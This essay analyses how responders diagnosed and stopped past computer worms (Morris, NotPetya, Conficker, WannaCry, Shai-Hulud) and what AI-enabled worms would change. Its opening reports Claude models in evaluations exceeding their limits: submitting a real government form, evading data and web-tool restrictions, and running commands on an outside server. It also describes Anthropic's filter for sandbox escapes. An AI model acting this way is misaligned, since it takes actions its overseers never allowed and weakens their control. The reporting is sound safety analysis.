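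The false tip came to light only after Anthropic widened its review. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) explains that Anthropic first focused on cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline, then added tests that deliberately used live websites. Connecting to the internet is normal in those tests, so it wasn't a warning sign, and the reviewers had to judge what the model did on each site.

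Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups the cases into four kinds: Claude ran commands on an outside server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data, or evaded limits on its own web tool. In one case, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after losing access to the practice copy. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins. They still show how long an AI developer can take to notice its own model's actions, even with a full record of them.

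Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had previously done so only for cybersecurity tests and some other high-risk ones. Search Engine Journal reports that the suspension will last until the company confirms that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such measure, a filter that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For anything the filter recognises, this cuts the delay between action and detection from months to almost nothing. Anthropic tested its newer measures on the cases in the October report, and they blocked every one. The company had already found those cases, so the test gives little indication of how many unfamiliar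 ones the measures would miss or how many false alarms they would raise.

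## How people diagnose a threat and gain authority to act

Before anyone can order a response to an alarm, people have to work out what the threat is, find someone with the authority to act, and persuade that person to accept the consequences. If the threat has already reached other organisations, someone also has to contact them and get them to cooperate. These steps took about a day in the Morris worm attack of 1988, and almost three months against the Conficker worm twenty years later. When a worm hit the shipping company Maersk in 2017, one executive decided on a response quickly and alone, but by then the worm had probably run out of machines to infect.

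### The Morris worm, 1988

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on the evening of Wednesday 2 November 1988, when the internet had about 60,000 computers. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) were on the team that analysed the worm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and they reconstructed the response hour by hour in *With Microscope and Tweezers*.

| US Eastern time | Hours since release | Event |
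|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 5:02 p.m. | 0 | The worm starts, probably at Cornell |
| After 10 p.m. | 5 | Staff at MIT's Media Lab notice it and take it for a local fault |
| Thursday, 2:28 a.m. | 9 | A NASA researcher posts the first warning |
| 5:58 a.m. | 13 | A Berkeley programmer publishes the first fix |
| 11:30 a.m. | 18 | Defence officials close the gateways between the military and research networks |
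| About 6 p.m. | 25 | The MIT team identifies a further route of attack |
| 10:18 p.m. | 29 | Berkeley publishes a fix for that route |
| Friday, noon | 43 | MIT announces that the worm does not destroy data |

The first people to see the worm at MIT misread it. Media Lab staff stopped the strange programs, saw that everything looked normal and went out to dinner. They then realised a worm was arriving by email, and by 11:40 p.m. they had cut the lab off from the campus network. Elsewhere at MIT, Richard Basch saw one odd log message at about 4 a.m. and ignored it because he had coursework to finish. He looked again around 8 a.m., found many more and started to investigate.

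Berkeley issued its first fix without a full diagnosis of the worm. The fix closed the one route of infection that Keith Bostic and his colleagues understood at the time. Bostic also advised administrators to rename a standard tool that the worm needed to assemble itself on each new machine, which stopped the worm even if it arrived by a route that nobody had found yet.

One of those routes went unfixed for most of Thursday because analyzing it took much less time than getting the result to someone who could use it. Ed Wang at Berkeley worked out the route at about 8 a.m. and emailed a colleague, who did not read the message until the crisis was over. The MIT team found the same route independently ten hours later, and Berkeley released its fix more than four hours after that.

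Many sites kept the worm out by disconnecting from the network, but this also cut them off from the warnings and fixes sent over it. At 3:10 a.m. the Media Lab notified its users that it would refuse outside mail until someone found a cure and a way of telling everyone about it "without using email". At 3:34 a.m. Andy Sudduth of Harvard, a friend of Morris, anonymously posted three steps that would stop the worm. Eichin and Rochlis write that his message was delayed by about 26 hours, but the time stamps they reproduce show that it took 50 hours to reach MIT, where the team first read it on Saturday afternoon.

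MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside connections, which let their teams keep exchanging findings but left their machines exposed. At MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, two graduate students began switching off network equipment at about 8 a.m. on Thursday, and people whose computers could not catch the worm complained. Three hours later the students compromised by restoring the network and unplugging only the vulnerable machines. By then they knew which machines the worm attacked, so they could contain it with less disruption.

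Nobody knew how far the worm had spread. The widely repeated figure of 6,000 machines began as a guess by MIT staff, who told a television crew that perhaps 10 per cent of their 2,000 computers were infected. Reporters applied that share to the whole internet. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford says only that the worm reached thousands of machines and disrupted connections for many days.

On 8 November, government agencies and university teams met near Washington to review the attack. The recommendations in *Post Mortem of 3 November Attack* mention a "quick response team" and a difficulty over who would be in charge. The law made NIST responsible for the security of unclassified systems and the National Security Agency for classified ones, and the recommendations concerned both. Later that month the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, founded the first national response team,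 the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. Sites under attack now had one place to report to and get warnings from.

### NotPetya at Maersk, 2017

NotPetya was a worm that displayed a ransom demand but was built to destroy data. It began spreading on 27 June 2017 through an update to M.E.Doc, a program for filing Ukrainian taxes. The British and US governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that the worm caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Maersk, the Danish firm that carries about a fifth of the world's shipping containers, used M.E.Doc.

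In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019), Adam Banks, who ran Maersk's technology at the time, said NotPetya infected 55,000 computers and 7,000 servers at the company in seven minutes and then ran out of targets. Maersk had installed the patch for the best-known flaw that NotPetya exploited. But an administrator with access to the whole network had logged on to the M.E.Doc server the day before, and the worm stole the administrator's credentials and used them to spread.

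Growing from one machine to 62,000 takes about 16 doublings, so Banks's figures imply a doubling time of roughly 26 seconds. At that rate, the worm would have infected only about 2,500 machines after five minutes. Stopping it then would have saved 96 per cent of its eventual victims, but stopping it two minutes later would have saved none.

Banks was at a photo shoot in Copenhagen and answered his phone at the third attempt. The operations centre in Britain told him that some offices had not started work when they should have, while others were suddenly logging off. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports that he checked for public holidays and unusual weather, ordered a shutdown of the entire network, and only then called the chief executive. The shutdown took six to eight hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec19 Interview* (2019) puts it at just over two hours, but even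 that is about 17 times as long as the worm needed.

The next day Maersk's *Cyber attack update* (2017) announced that the company had contained the problem, partly by shutting down systems. If Banks is right that the network collapsed in seven minutes, the shutdown could have saved little. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked. But his memory is not exact, since he remembered everyone leaving that office by 11 a.m., and Fortune (2017) reported at the time that the attack began in the afternoon. Maersk's later head of security, Andy Powell, also said the network collapsed in seven minutes, but that most of the damage happened within an hour, according to The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. Even an hour would have been too little time to shut down the systems.

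Maersk could not simply restore its machines from backups. Its Windows network depended on Active Directory, which records every user and computer and what each is allowed to do. About 150 servers around the world held copies of this record and kept each other updated. This protected the company if one server failed, but NotPetya wiped nearly all of them, and nobody could find a separate backup. One server in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it. BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory*, drawing on a *Wired* account, reports that the local connection was too slow to send the data, so staff carried a hard drive to England by way of Nigeria. Banks and Powell both placed the server in Lagos, perhaps because the drive passed through Nigeria.

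Banks estimated that the surviving copy saved up to four weeks. Even with it, Maersk needed nine days to restore Active Directory and three months to bring the whole business back online. According to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*, Maersk's chairman said staff and contractors installed 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, work he would normally have expected to take six months.

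### The Conficker Working Group, 2008 onwards

The Conficker worm began to spread in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. Over fifteen hours, one research institute's monitor recorded a rise in infection attempts from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000 an hour, which implies a doubling time of under three hours. Conficker did little visible damage. It joined infected machines into a botnet, a network of remotely controlled computers, and the worm's author could have used millions of them for an attack.

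To collect those orders, every infected machine generated the same list of 250 domain names (website addresses) each day and tried to contact them. The worm's author needed to register only one of them and put new instructions there. Researchers soon worked out how the worm produced its lists, so they could predict the names and register them first.

Doing this every day required help from the registries, the organisations that each manage all names with a given ending, such as .com or .cn. In late January 2009 Microsoft asked the .biz registry for help, and ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names worldwide, waived its registration fees for security reasons for the first time. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009) dates the group's mailing list to 28 January. The main participants then met in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February, at an ICANN conference arranged for other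 reasons. On 12 February, twelve weeks after the outbreak, they announced the Conficker Working Group, having registered every name on the worm's lists for the next ten days.

Conficker's author responded within days. A version found on 16 February could receive updates without contacting a domain, and another, Conficker C, appeared later that month. From 1 April, Conficker C would generate 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 national domain endings. Researchers had analyzed it by 8 March, which left about three weeks to persuade registries around the world to help. Most national registries had no formal ties to ICANN, as SecurityWeek notes. But nearly all of them cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked every name.

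The method left almost no room for error. If the group missed one name in 10,000, it would have a better than even chance of missing at least one of the 7,500 names that the earlier versions generated in a month. Every infected machine tried all 250 names each day, so one missed name could expose the entire botnet. In March the group missed at least two names, mostly through human error, and the author used them to move more machines to Conficker C. Each machine with that version tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single missed name would reach about 1 per cent of those machines in a day.

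The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review funded by the Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members of the group. Nearly all of them thought the group had kept the botnet out of its author's control. As far as anyone knows, this is true of the older versions, but it is not true of Conficker C. A week after 1 April, the author used direct connections between machines running that version to update them and install a spam program and fake antivirus software. It is also unclear how hard the author was trying. Some members suspected that the publicity had scared the author off, in which case blocking the domains only partly explains the group's success.

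The members judged the effort to remove the worm much more harshly, and some called it an "absolute failure". A year after the outbreak, between five and thirteen million computers still carried the older versions. The group had concentrated on the domains and never organised its contacts with internet providers, which could have told customers about their infections. Many owners also ran pirated copies of Windows and seldom installed updates. The group had limited what the worm's author could do with it, but the worm kept spreading.

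The blocking had to continue because the infections remained. Members told the Rendon Group that they should have prepared for a long effort, agreed on a goal early and split into smaller teams sooner. They also wanted two to five paid staff for the daily work, which volunteers had been doing on nights and weekends. When asked whether they could have handled two such worms at once, one member said they would have found a way and another said there was no chance.

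### What speeds a decision and what slows it

The Conficker group saved a lot of time because many of its members already knew and trusted each other. One member estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the participants had worked together on earlier threats. But a group of acquaintances can overlook people it needs. One researcher joined more than a month late because nobody had invited him, and the US government's response team was not on the mailing list until mid-March. By then the list was growing towards 300 people, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it.

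In 1988 the lack of such ties caused delay. When the MIT team phoned Berkeley early on Friday to exchange analyses, they had trouble convincing the person who answered that they were not the attackers. Trust had no effect on Maersk's shutdown, but it helped the company afterwards. Maersk was open about the attack from the start, and port authorities let it move goods for four weeks without customs clearance, on the understanding that it would file the paperwork later.

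Clear ownership helps most when the threat stays inside one organisation. Banks was responsible for the whole network, so he could order the shutdown, and the students at MIT could switch off equipment in their own laboratory. Nobody was responsible for the internet as a whole in either 1988 or 2008. The Conficker group described itself as a coalition of the willing whose members would leave if anyone tried to give them orders, which made it hard to hold anyone accountable for a missed domain.

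Even at Maersk, it was less clear who was in charge than it looked. Its crisis plans dealt with the loss of a single site, such as a port, and left decisions to the managers there. In any crisis, the company now first asks whether the problem is local or global, because the answer determines who takes charge. This would have made the response to NotPetya much smoother, Banks thought. But people still could not have acted fast enough to stop a worm that spread in seven minutes, so Maersk now also lets software disconnect suspicious machines before anyone contacts their owners.

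People also hesitate because a response has a certain cost and an uncertain benefit. Suppose a shutdown costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* if the alarm is real, which has probability *p*. On average, shutting down is worthwhile if

*p × L > C*

NotPetya reduced Maersk's profits by $250–300 million. If a $5 million precautionary shutdown could have prevented a $250 million loss, it would have been worthwhile even with a 3 per cent chance that the attack was real. Few managers would act on those odds without advance permission, because the cost of a false alarm is easier to see than the loss a shutdown prevented. Waiting for more evidence gives them a better estimate of the chance that an attack is real, but leaves less for a shutdown to save.

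Banks accepted the disruption of a shutdown before he knew what was wrong. He made a similar decision about recovery. Microsoft could decrypt Maersk's computers only one at a time, so he gave them up and rebuilt everything. He believed this saved eight to ten days compared with waiting for antivirus companies to find a remedy. By contrast, MIT's network managers refused to cut the university off in 1988. The result was tolerable because the worm did not destroy data, but they could not have known that on Thursday morning. The Conficker group blocked some legitimate websites by mistake, but it received few complaints and restored the sites quickly. Holding back for fear of overreacting would have done more harm than these mistakes did.

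Legal doubt hardly mattered at Maersk or in the university laboratories, because people there were switching off their own equipment. The Conficker group faced serious legal doubt because it needed to control domain names that belonged to others or that other countries managed. Some registries said they would need a court order to block a name already registered, and a few said the request broke national rules. China's registry acted faster than most. Some analysts believed it took over registered names without first checking who owned them, which would have caused an outcry in many other countries.

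The law also hindered the removal of the worm. Rodney Joffe, who led the group in its later stages, complained that rules against running programs on a computer without its owner's permission had kept researchers from releasing software to disable malicious programs. Such rules have a purpose, since faulty software could damage millions of machines at once. But a legislature can decide in advance who may authorise these releases, which is much harder to do during an outbreak.

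Reliance on the attacked network slowed both the 1988 response and Maersk's. Maersk's desk phones ran over the network that Banks had shut down, so he sent his assistant to write phone numbers on a sheet of paper and sent security analysts to a café to find out what was happening elsewhere. Staff kept in touch through WhatsApp. The index to the company's backups was on an infected server. Conficker left the internet working, so the group responding to it could coordinate by email throughout. But Conficker C blocked infected computers from reaching the websites of Microsoft and the main antivirus companies, where the computers' owners would have looked for help.

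## How spread is stopped: filters, kill switches and patches

Once responders have the authority to act, they can stop a worm by blocking its traffic, disabling something every copy needs, or removing the flaw that lets it in. In 1988 Berkeley's programmers used two of these methods when they patched flaws and recommended renaming a tool the worm needed. The three methods require different knowledge and depend on different people.

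| | Filter | Kill switch | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What responders must know | Which machines carry the worm, or what its traffic looks like | What every copy depends on | What the flaw is and how to repair it safely |
| Who must act | Network operators, above all the largest | Whoever controls the thing the copies need | The software's maker, then the owner of each machine |
| Time to take effect | Minutes if automatic, hours by hand | Almost none once someone uses it | Days to write, weeks or months to install |
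| Main weakness | Routes without a filter | Copies that no longer need the same thing | Owners who don't install it |

### Filters

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how quickly filters would have to start working to contain a worm. They thought patches were too slow for an outbreak in progress. After Code Red, it took sixteen days to patch most of the vulnerable servers, and thousands were still unpatched after six weeks. A filter needs less preparation because its designers only have to recognise the worm, not understand or repair the flaw it exploits.

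The simulations compared two kinds of filter. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines that carry the worm, so responders have to identify each of those machines. Content filtering blocks any message that contains a pattern of data typical of the worm, and one pattern is enough to stop every copy as long as the copies look alike.

The simulated worm could infect 360,000 machines, and each infected machine tried 10 random addresses per second, about twice the rate calculated earlier for Code Red. In the first set of simulations, every network in the world took part in the defence and received each warning at the same moment. Moore and colleagues ran each case at least 100 times and counted the infections after 24 hours. They judged each defence by the infection level that 95 per cent of runs stayed below, because a worm that happens to find a few victims early spreads much faster than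 average.

To keep infections below 1 per cent, blacklisting had to take effect within 20 minutes. Content filtering had two hours.

The growth equation explains the difference. With these settings, an infected machine initially infects *β* = 3 others per hour. If blacklisting takes a time *R* to block each newly infected machine, that machine infects about *βR* others first. The outbreak dies out only if this number is below one, so the condition is

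*R < 1/β*

which is 20 minutes here. Content filtering lets the worm spread freely until the filter starts, and then stops all of it. If responders will tolerate the infection of a small share *q* of the *N* vulnerable machines, they have about

*R = ln(qN) / β*

By this calculation, an average outbreak reaches 1 per cent of 360,000 machines in 2.7 hours. The two-hour limit leaves a margin for unusually fast outbreaks.

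A worm that spreads twice as fast leaves half as much time for blacklisting or content filtering. For a worm that tries 100 addresses per second, Moore and colleagues found that blacklisting had to take effect within three minutes to keep infections below 10 per cent, and content filtering within 18. At 1,000 addresses per second, content filtering had to take effect within two minutes. With Slammer's measured doubling time, the formulas give about 12 seconds for blacklisting and just under two minutes for content filtering to meet the same limit. That is too little time for people to meet and decide, so a filter against such a worm has to start automatically.

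The second set of simulations dropped the assumption that every network takes part. Moore and colleagues placed about 339,000 of the machines that Code Red had infected on a map of the internet's 11,582 separate networks, and tested content filters with a two-hour reaction time. The worm could still reach more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines when 75 per cent of customer networks filtered their own connections, but it reached less than 5 per cent when only the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered everything they carried. Large providers matter because they also carry traffic between other networks. The top ten alone covered roughly nine tenths of the routes between vulnerable machines.

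Even very good coverage failed against faster worms. With instantly reacting filters at the top 100 providers, a worm trying 100 addresses per second could still infect 18 per cent of the machines within a day, because about 1 per cent of the routes between vulnerable machines had no filter. Without any filters, the number of infected machines would double every minute and a half. A rough calculation suggests that it could still double about every two hours through the unfiltered routes.

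These results favour an agreement among a few dozen large providers over a campaign to recruit thousands of smaller networks. The providers would need to agree in advance, since the Conficker group took weeks to bring in the domain registries it needed. The simulations cover only worms that search for targets at random and whose copies look alike. If a worm changed its appearance on each machine, filters would need a new description every time, and content filtering would work no better than blacklisting.

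### WannaCry, 2017

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted its victims' files and demanded a ransom. It used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed for a flaw in Windows. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, according to Quartz's *Inside the digital heist that terrorized the world*, and exactly a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that included the exploit. The worm began to spread on 12 May, 59 days after the patch.

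It hit Britain's National Health Service (NHS) especially hard. The timeline below combines hospital events from the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) with MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), an account by Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who found the kill switch.

| British time, 12 May | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 a.m. | The worm starts to spread |
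| Late morning | The first NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, report problems |
| 1:06 p.m. | NHS England's emergency team hears of the attack |
| About 2:30 p.m. | Hutchins comes home from lunch and starts to investigate |
| About 4 p.m. | The kill switch takes effect, and NHS England declares a major incident |
| About 6:30 p.m. | Hutchins and others work out what the kill switch has done |
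| 6:45 p.m. | NHS England takes charge of the health service's response |

Hutchins ran a copy of the worm on an isolated test machine and saw it try to contact a web address that nobody had registered. He registered it, as he had done with several thousand others in the previous year to count infected machines and look for ways to disable malicious programs. WannaCry checked this address before it encrypted anything and shut down if it got an answer. According to Halstead and Righetti, this halted the attack seven hours after it began.

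Hutchins did not know this at first. An employee who examined the code told him that registering the address had caused the encryption. Another researcher then reported the opposite. Hutchins ran the worm once with the address available and once without, and it encrypted his test files only when it could not reach the address. By the time anyone understood the response, it had been working for more than two hours.

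Nobody knows why the worm's authors included this check. Hutchins suspected it was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis, because some test systems answer every web request, even for addresses that don't exist. Halstead and Righetti mention the possibility that the worm got out before its authors meant to release it.

The kill switch stopped most of the damage, but it did not fully contain the worm. In 2017 Hutchins wrote that it had prevented further spread. His later article, MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), corrects this, saying that the encryption stopped but the worm kept spreading and still turns up in internet traffic. He estimates that it reached between 3 million and 16 million computers, though it encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand. Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*, a report from the security company Sophos, likewise reports that WannaCry was still affecting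 thousands of computers more than two years after the outbreak.

The protection also depended on keeping one web address online. Attackers flooded it with traffic, and Hutchins spent weeks defending it with help from other companies, according to Connecticut College's *The Attack*. Halstead and Righetti note that some firewall operators and internet providers may have blocked the address because it looked malicious, which would have exposed the machines they were trying to protect. Anyone with a copy of the worm could also remove the check or change the address. A version with a new address appeared by 15 May, and Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) describes how the company registered that address too.

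### The effect on British hospitals

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, locking staff out of devices at 34. The other 46 were not counted as infected, but many had shut down email and other systems as a precaution or lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. The National Audit Office blames some of these shutdowns on a lack of timely advice from national bodies. The worm also locked computers at 595 general practices.

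NHS England estimated that the attack led to about 19,000 cancelled appointments, including at least 139 for patients urgently referred for possible cancer. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, but nobody counted the diverted ambulances or the cancelled appointments at general practices.

On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had told the trusts to install the patch. It could not force them to, and the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. Older machines running Windows XP had no patch until after the attack, and hospitals could not update some scanners themselves because the manufacturers managed the software. But even without patching, a trust could have kept the worm out by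 setting its internet firewall to block the traffic that WannaCry used.

Confusion over who was in charge also slowed the response. The health department had a plan for a cyber attack but had never tested it locally. Staff reported the attack to several national bodies and to the police, and many could not receive official emails because their trusts had switched email off. When NHS England took charge at 6:45 p.m., the kill switch had been working for almost three hours.

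The kill switch probably spared other hospitals. Of the 34 trusts with locked devices, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east, which NHS England thinks the worm reached earlier in the day. Another 21 trusts had machines that contacted the kill-switch address but did not lock. Some of these machines may have been infected after Hutchins registered the address, though others may only have been checking it as a security measure.

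### How much was luck?

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused between $1 billion and $4 billion of damage. They estimate that a worst-case version in 2017, with no kill switch and no patch for its victims, could have caused about $100 billion.

Halstead and Righetti's simplest calculation starts with 230,000 infections after seven hours and a doubling time of 1.2 hours. At that rate, the total would have reached about 8 million after another six hours. After another thirteen hours instead of six, it would have exceeded the roughly 400 million computers that ran a vulnerable version of Windows, at a cost of $3.9 trillion. They consider such totals far too high. The worm would have slowed as it ran out of targets, and defenders would have had time to disconnect machines. The cost per machine would also have fallen, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already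 have stopped work. They give more weight to scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's, in which a similar worm encrypts roughly 30 to 73 million computers and causes $85–193 billion of damage.

The growth figures in the simple calculation are also hard to reconcile. At 1.2 hours per doubling, the worm would have doubled fewer than six times in seven hours, so it would have needed to start on about 4,000 machines. Either the attackers had a large head start or the worm spread faster in the first hours. The calculation also uses the same doubling time for the case without the patch. WannaCry searched random addresses, so it would have spread faster if more machines had been vulnerable. If owners had patched half the vulnerable machines by 12 May, removing the patch would have cut the doubling time from 72 minutes to about 36. Responders would then have had less time than the worst-case model suggests,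 even if its damage estimate is about right.

The $100 billion worst case also assumes there was no patch, so luck explains only part of the gap between that figure and the actual damage. The patch was a deliberate defence, though it was lucky that Microsoft released it before the exploit became public. The kill switch was luck, since the attackers had no need to include one. Finding it within hours depended less on luck, because Hutchins looked for such addresses as part of his job. But he was on holiday that week, and if he had registered the address five hours later, steady growth would have brought the total to about 4 million.

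The attack also came on a Friday. Most general practices close at weekends, and by Sunday evening 44 per cent of them had installed the necessary patches. If WannaCry had arrived on a Monday without a kill switch, they would have had to patch their computers while treating patients and while the worm was still encrypting files.

### Shai-Hulud, 2025

A planned kill switch is more reliable than an accidental one. The npm registry, an online library of reusable JavaScript code, has something close to a planned one because a single company, GitHub, controls what it distributes. Developers download npm's code in bundles called packages and build them into their own software. Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in September 2025, stole developers' credentials and used them to add itself to other packages they maintained.

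KrebsOnSecurity (2025) dates the first infected package to about 17:58 UTC on 14 September. GitHub learned of the attack the same day and stopped it, although a researcher at the security company Aikido said that after the first victim, "there was no stopping it". In *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, GitHub reports that it removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained signs of the worm. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published its alert, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), on 23 September, nine days after the attack began.

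GitHub's upload block was a content filter with complete coverage, because every new infected package had to pass through the registry. In the 2003 simulations, even the 100 largest internet providers could not achieve complete coverage. Unlike the Conficker group, GitHub also didn't need anyone else's agreement.

Removing the packages did not clean the computers of developers who had already downloaded them, nor did it cancel the credentials the worm had stolen. MalwareTech describes the same problem in company networks, where security staff often rebuild an infected computer but leave a stolen password active because changing it might interrupt a service. The attacker can then log in again. GitHub planned to limit the damage from future thefts with stricter login checks and a seven-day lifetime for the credentials developers use to publish packages. It chose to introduce these rules gradually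 to avoid disrupting developers.

A second version of the worm arrived before GitHub had finished. Aikido detected it at 5:10 a.m. Central European Time on 24 November, about two weeks before npm's 9 December deadline for cancelling an older type of credential. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages, with over 20 million weekly downloads combined. On 25 November, NCSC New Zealand's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) warned that this version could also destroy data, which the first could not.

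The second outbreak was larger than the first, but probably by less than a factor of two. More than 500 packages were infected in September and 796 in November. Some reports made the second outbreak look a hundred times as large. Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025) compares about 180 infected packages in September with more than 19,000 repositories, or online code folders, within a few hours in November. The worm used public repositories to publish stolen credentials, so the November figure largely measures theft, not the number of packages that could infect someone else.

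Central removal stopped each outbreak from growing but did not prevent the next one. In 2026, the Miasma worm spread through similar trust between programmers. Central removal also depends on a single gatekeeper. Slammer copied itself directly from machine to machine, so no company could have removed it this way.

### The race to patch

A patch protects a machine even if the attacker changes the worm's appearance or removes its kill switch, as long as the worm still needs the same flaw. An AI worm might switch to another flaw. For an ordinary worm, the main difficulty is getting the patch to every machine in time.

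Shakkottai and Srikant compared two ways of distributing a patch during an outbreak like Code Red. In the first, machines download it from a fixed number of servers. The servers work at a constant rate while the worm grows exponentially, so it soon overtakes them. An infected machine takes half an hour to infect another. Even if each server could deliver 300 patches in that time, the worm would reach about 200,000 machines in seven hours. Clearing it would take about 25 hours.

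In the second method, every patched machine passes the patch on, so the patch spreads exponentially as well. Suppose it grows *γ* times as fast as the worm. It then reaches all *N* machines after a time of about (ln *N*)/(*γβ*), and by then the worm has grown to roughly

*N^(1/γ)*

machines. With *γ* = 2 and 360,000 machines, this is 600. Shakkottai and Srikant put the peak at about a thousand machines and the time to clear the worm at five hours. Doubling the speed of a patch that spreads in this way therefore helps far more than adding capacity to a few servers.

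The model assumes that a patch is ready when the worm is still rare and that every machine installs it on arrival. In practice the maker has to write and test it first, because a faulty security update can itself disable machines. Owners also delay. Halstead and Righetti collected several measurements of how long installation takes:

| Software and period | Time to install a patch or resolve a flaw |
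|---|---|
| Various programs, 2008–14 | Half of users after 15 to 268 days, depending on the program |
| Microsoft Exchange email servers, 2021 | 80 per cent after 10 days, over 92 per cent after 23 |
| Windows, 2021 | 80 to 90 per cent after a month |
| Serious flaws found in companies' security tests | Median of 112 days in 2017 and 37 days in 2025 |

Patching seems to have become faster, though these figures cover different software and measure different things. Attackers were already exploiting the Exchange flaws, which probably made owners patch sooner. For widely used software today, Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90 per cent of patch installations happen within two weeks to three months. They call this a judgement because they found little recent data.

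Attackers have sometimes needed much less time. WannaCry appeared 28 days after the Shadow Brokers published the exploit it used, and Witty appeared a day after the flaw it used was disclosed. AI now makes it easier to turn a published flaw into an attack. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that in September 2025 a research team quickly reproduced hundreds of known flaws from public information. Halstead and Righetti say AI models were still weak at developing exploits when the two began their survey in 2025, but improved dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

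Their survey had asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the most powerful kind of exploit, one that spreads without any action by the victim and works against widely used software. The median security expert answered 2031 and the median forecaster 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. These findings concern ability and do not give an average time from disclosure to attack. But if an exploit takes hours to write and a patch takes weeks to install, slow installation causes most of the period of danger.

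Owners also have many more patches to install. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, but because the total has doubled, so has the number they exploit, to about 1,400 so far in 2026. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). An organisation that tests every update before installing it could fall behind even if it works as fast as it did a year ago.

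Many of the flaws AI finds have no patch yet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The list marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent were fixed. Some of the remaining reports may be recent, and a flaw known only to its finder and the maintainer is less dangerous than a published one. But attackers with similar AI models may find the same flaws before the maintainers fix them.

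AI could eventually help defenders more than attackers, because software makers can use it to find flaws before releasing a product. Halstead and Righetti expect this benefit to begin 6 to 12 months after suitable tools become available, as new software replaces old. They expect the risk to rise in the first two weeks to three months, because AI helps people find flaws and write exploits and patches much faster, but does not speed up installing the patches nearly as much.

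During that period, organisations can reduce the harm from flaws they have not patched. For example, firewall settings would have protected NHS trusts from WannaCry. MalwareTech also recommends limiting the use of powerful administrator accounts, so that an intruder on one computer cannot easily take over the rest. He bases his argument on CrowdStrike's figure that intruders take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to another. If an organisation needs 30 minutes to contain an intrusion, the average attacker has already reached a second computer, even if software analyses the alert instantly.

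## Automatic brakes and what happens when they fail

Harm that grows in seconds is too fast for a security team to stop, even if the team cuts the time it takes to contain an intruder from 30 minutes to 20. At its early pace, the Slammer worm would double 35 times during a five-minute phone call, more than twice as many doublings as it needed to infect every vulnerable machine. Only software that acts automatically, with authorisation given in advance, can stop something that fast. Financial markets have used such automatic brakes since 1988 and record trades to the second, so they offer some of the best evidence on how these brakes work and fail.

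### The parts of a brake

An automatic brake has four parts: something it measures, a threshold, an action and a rule for restarting. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) has one for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Many traders leave standing orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger another.

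*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes how the brake worked in 2010. The exchange's software stopped all trades for five seconds if a chain of these orders would have moved the price by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6 per cent. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. Trading then restarted with an auction, as it does at the start of each day.

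### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

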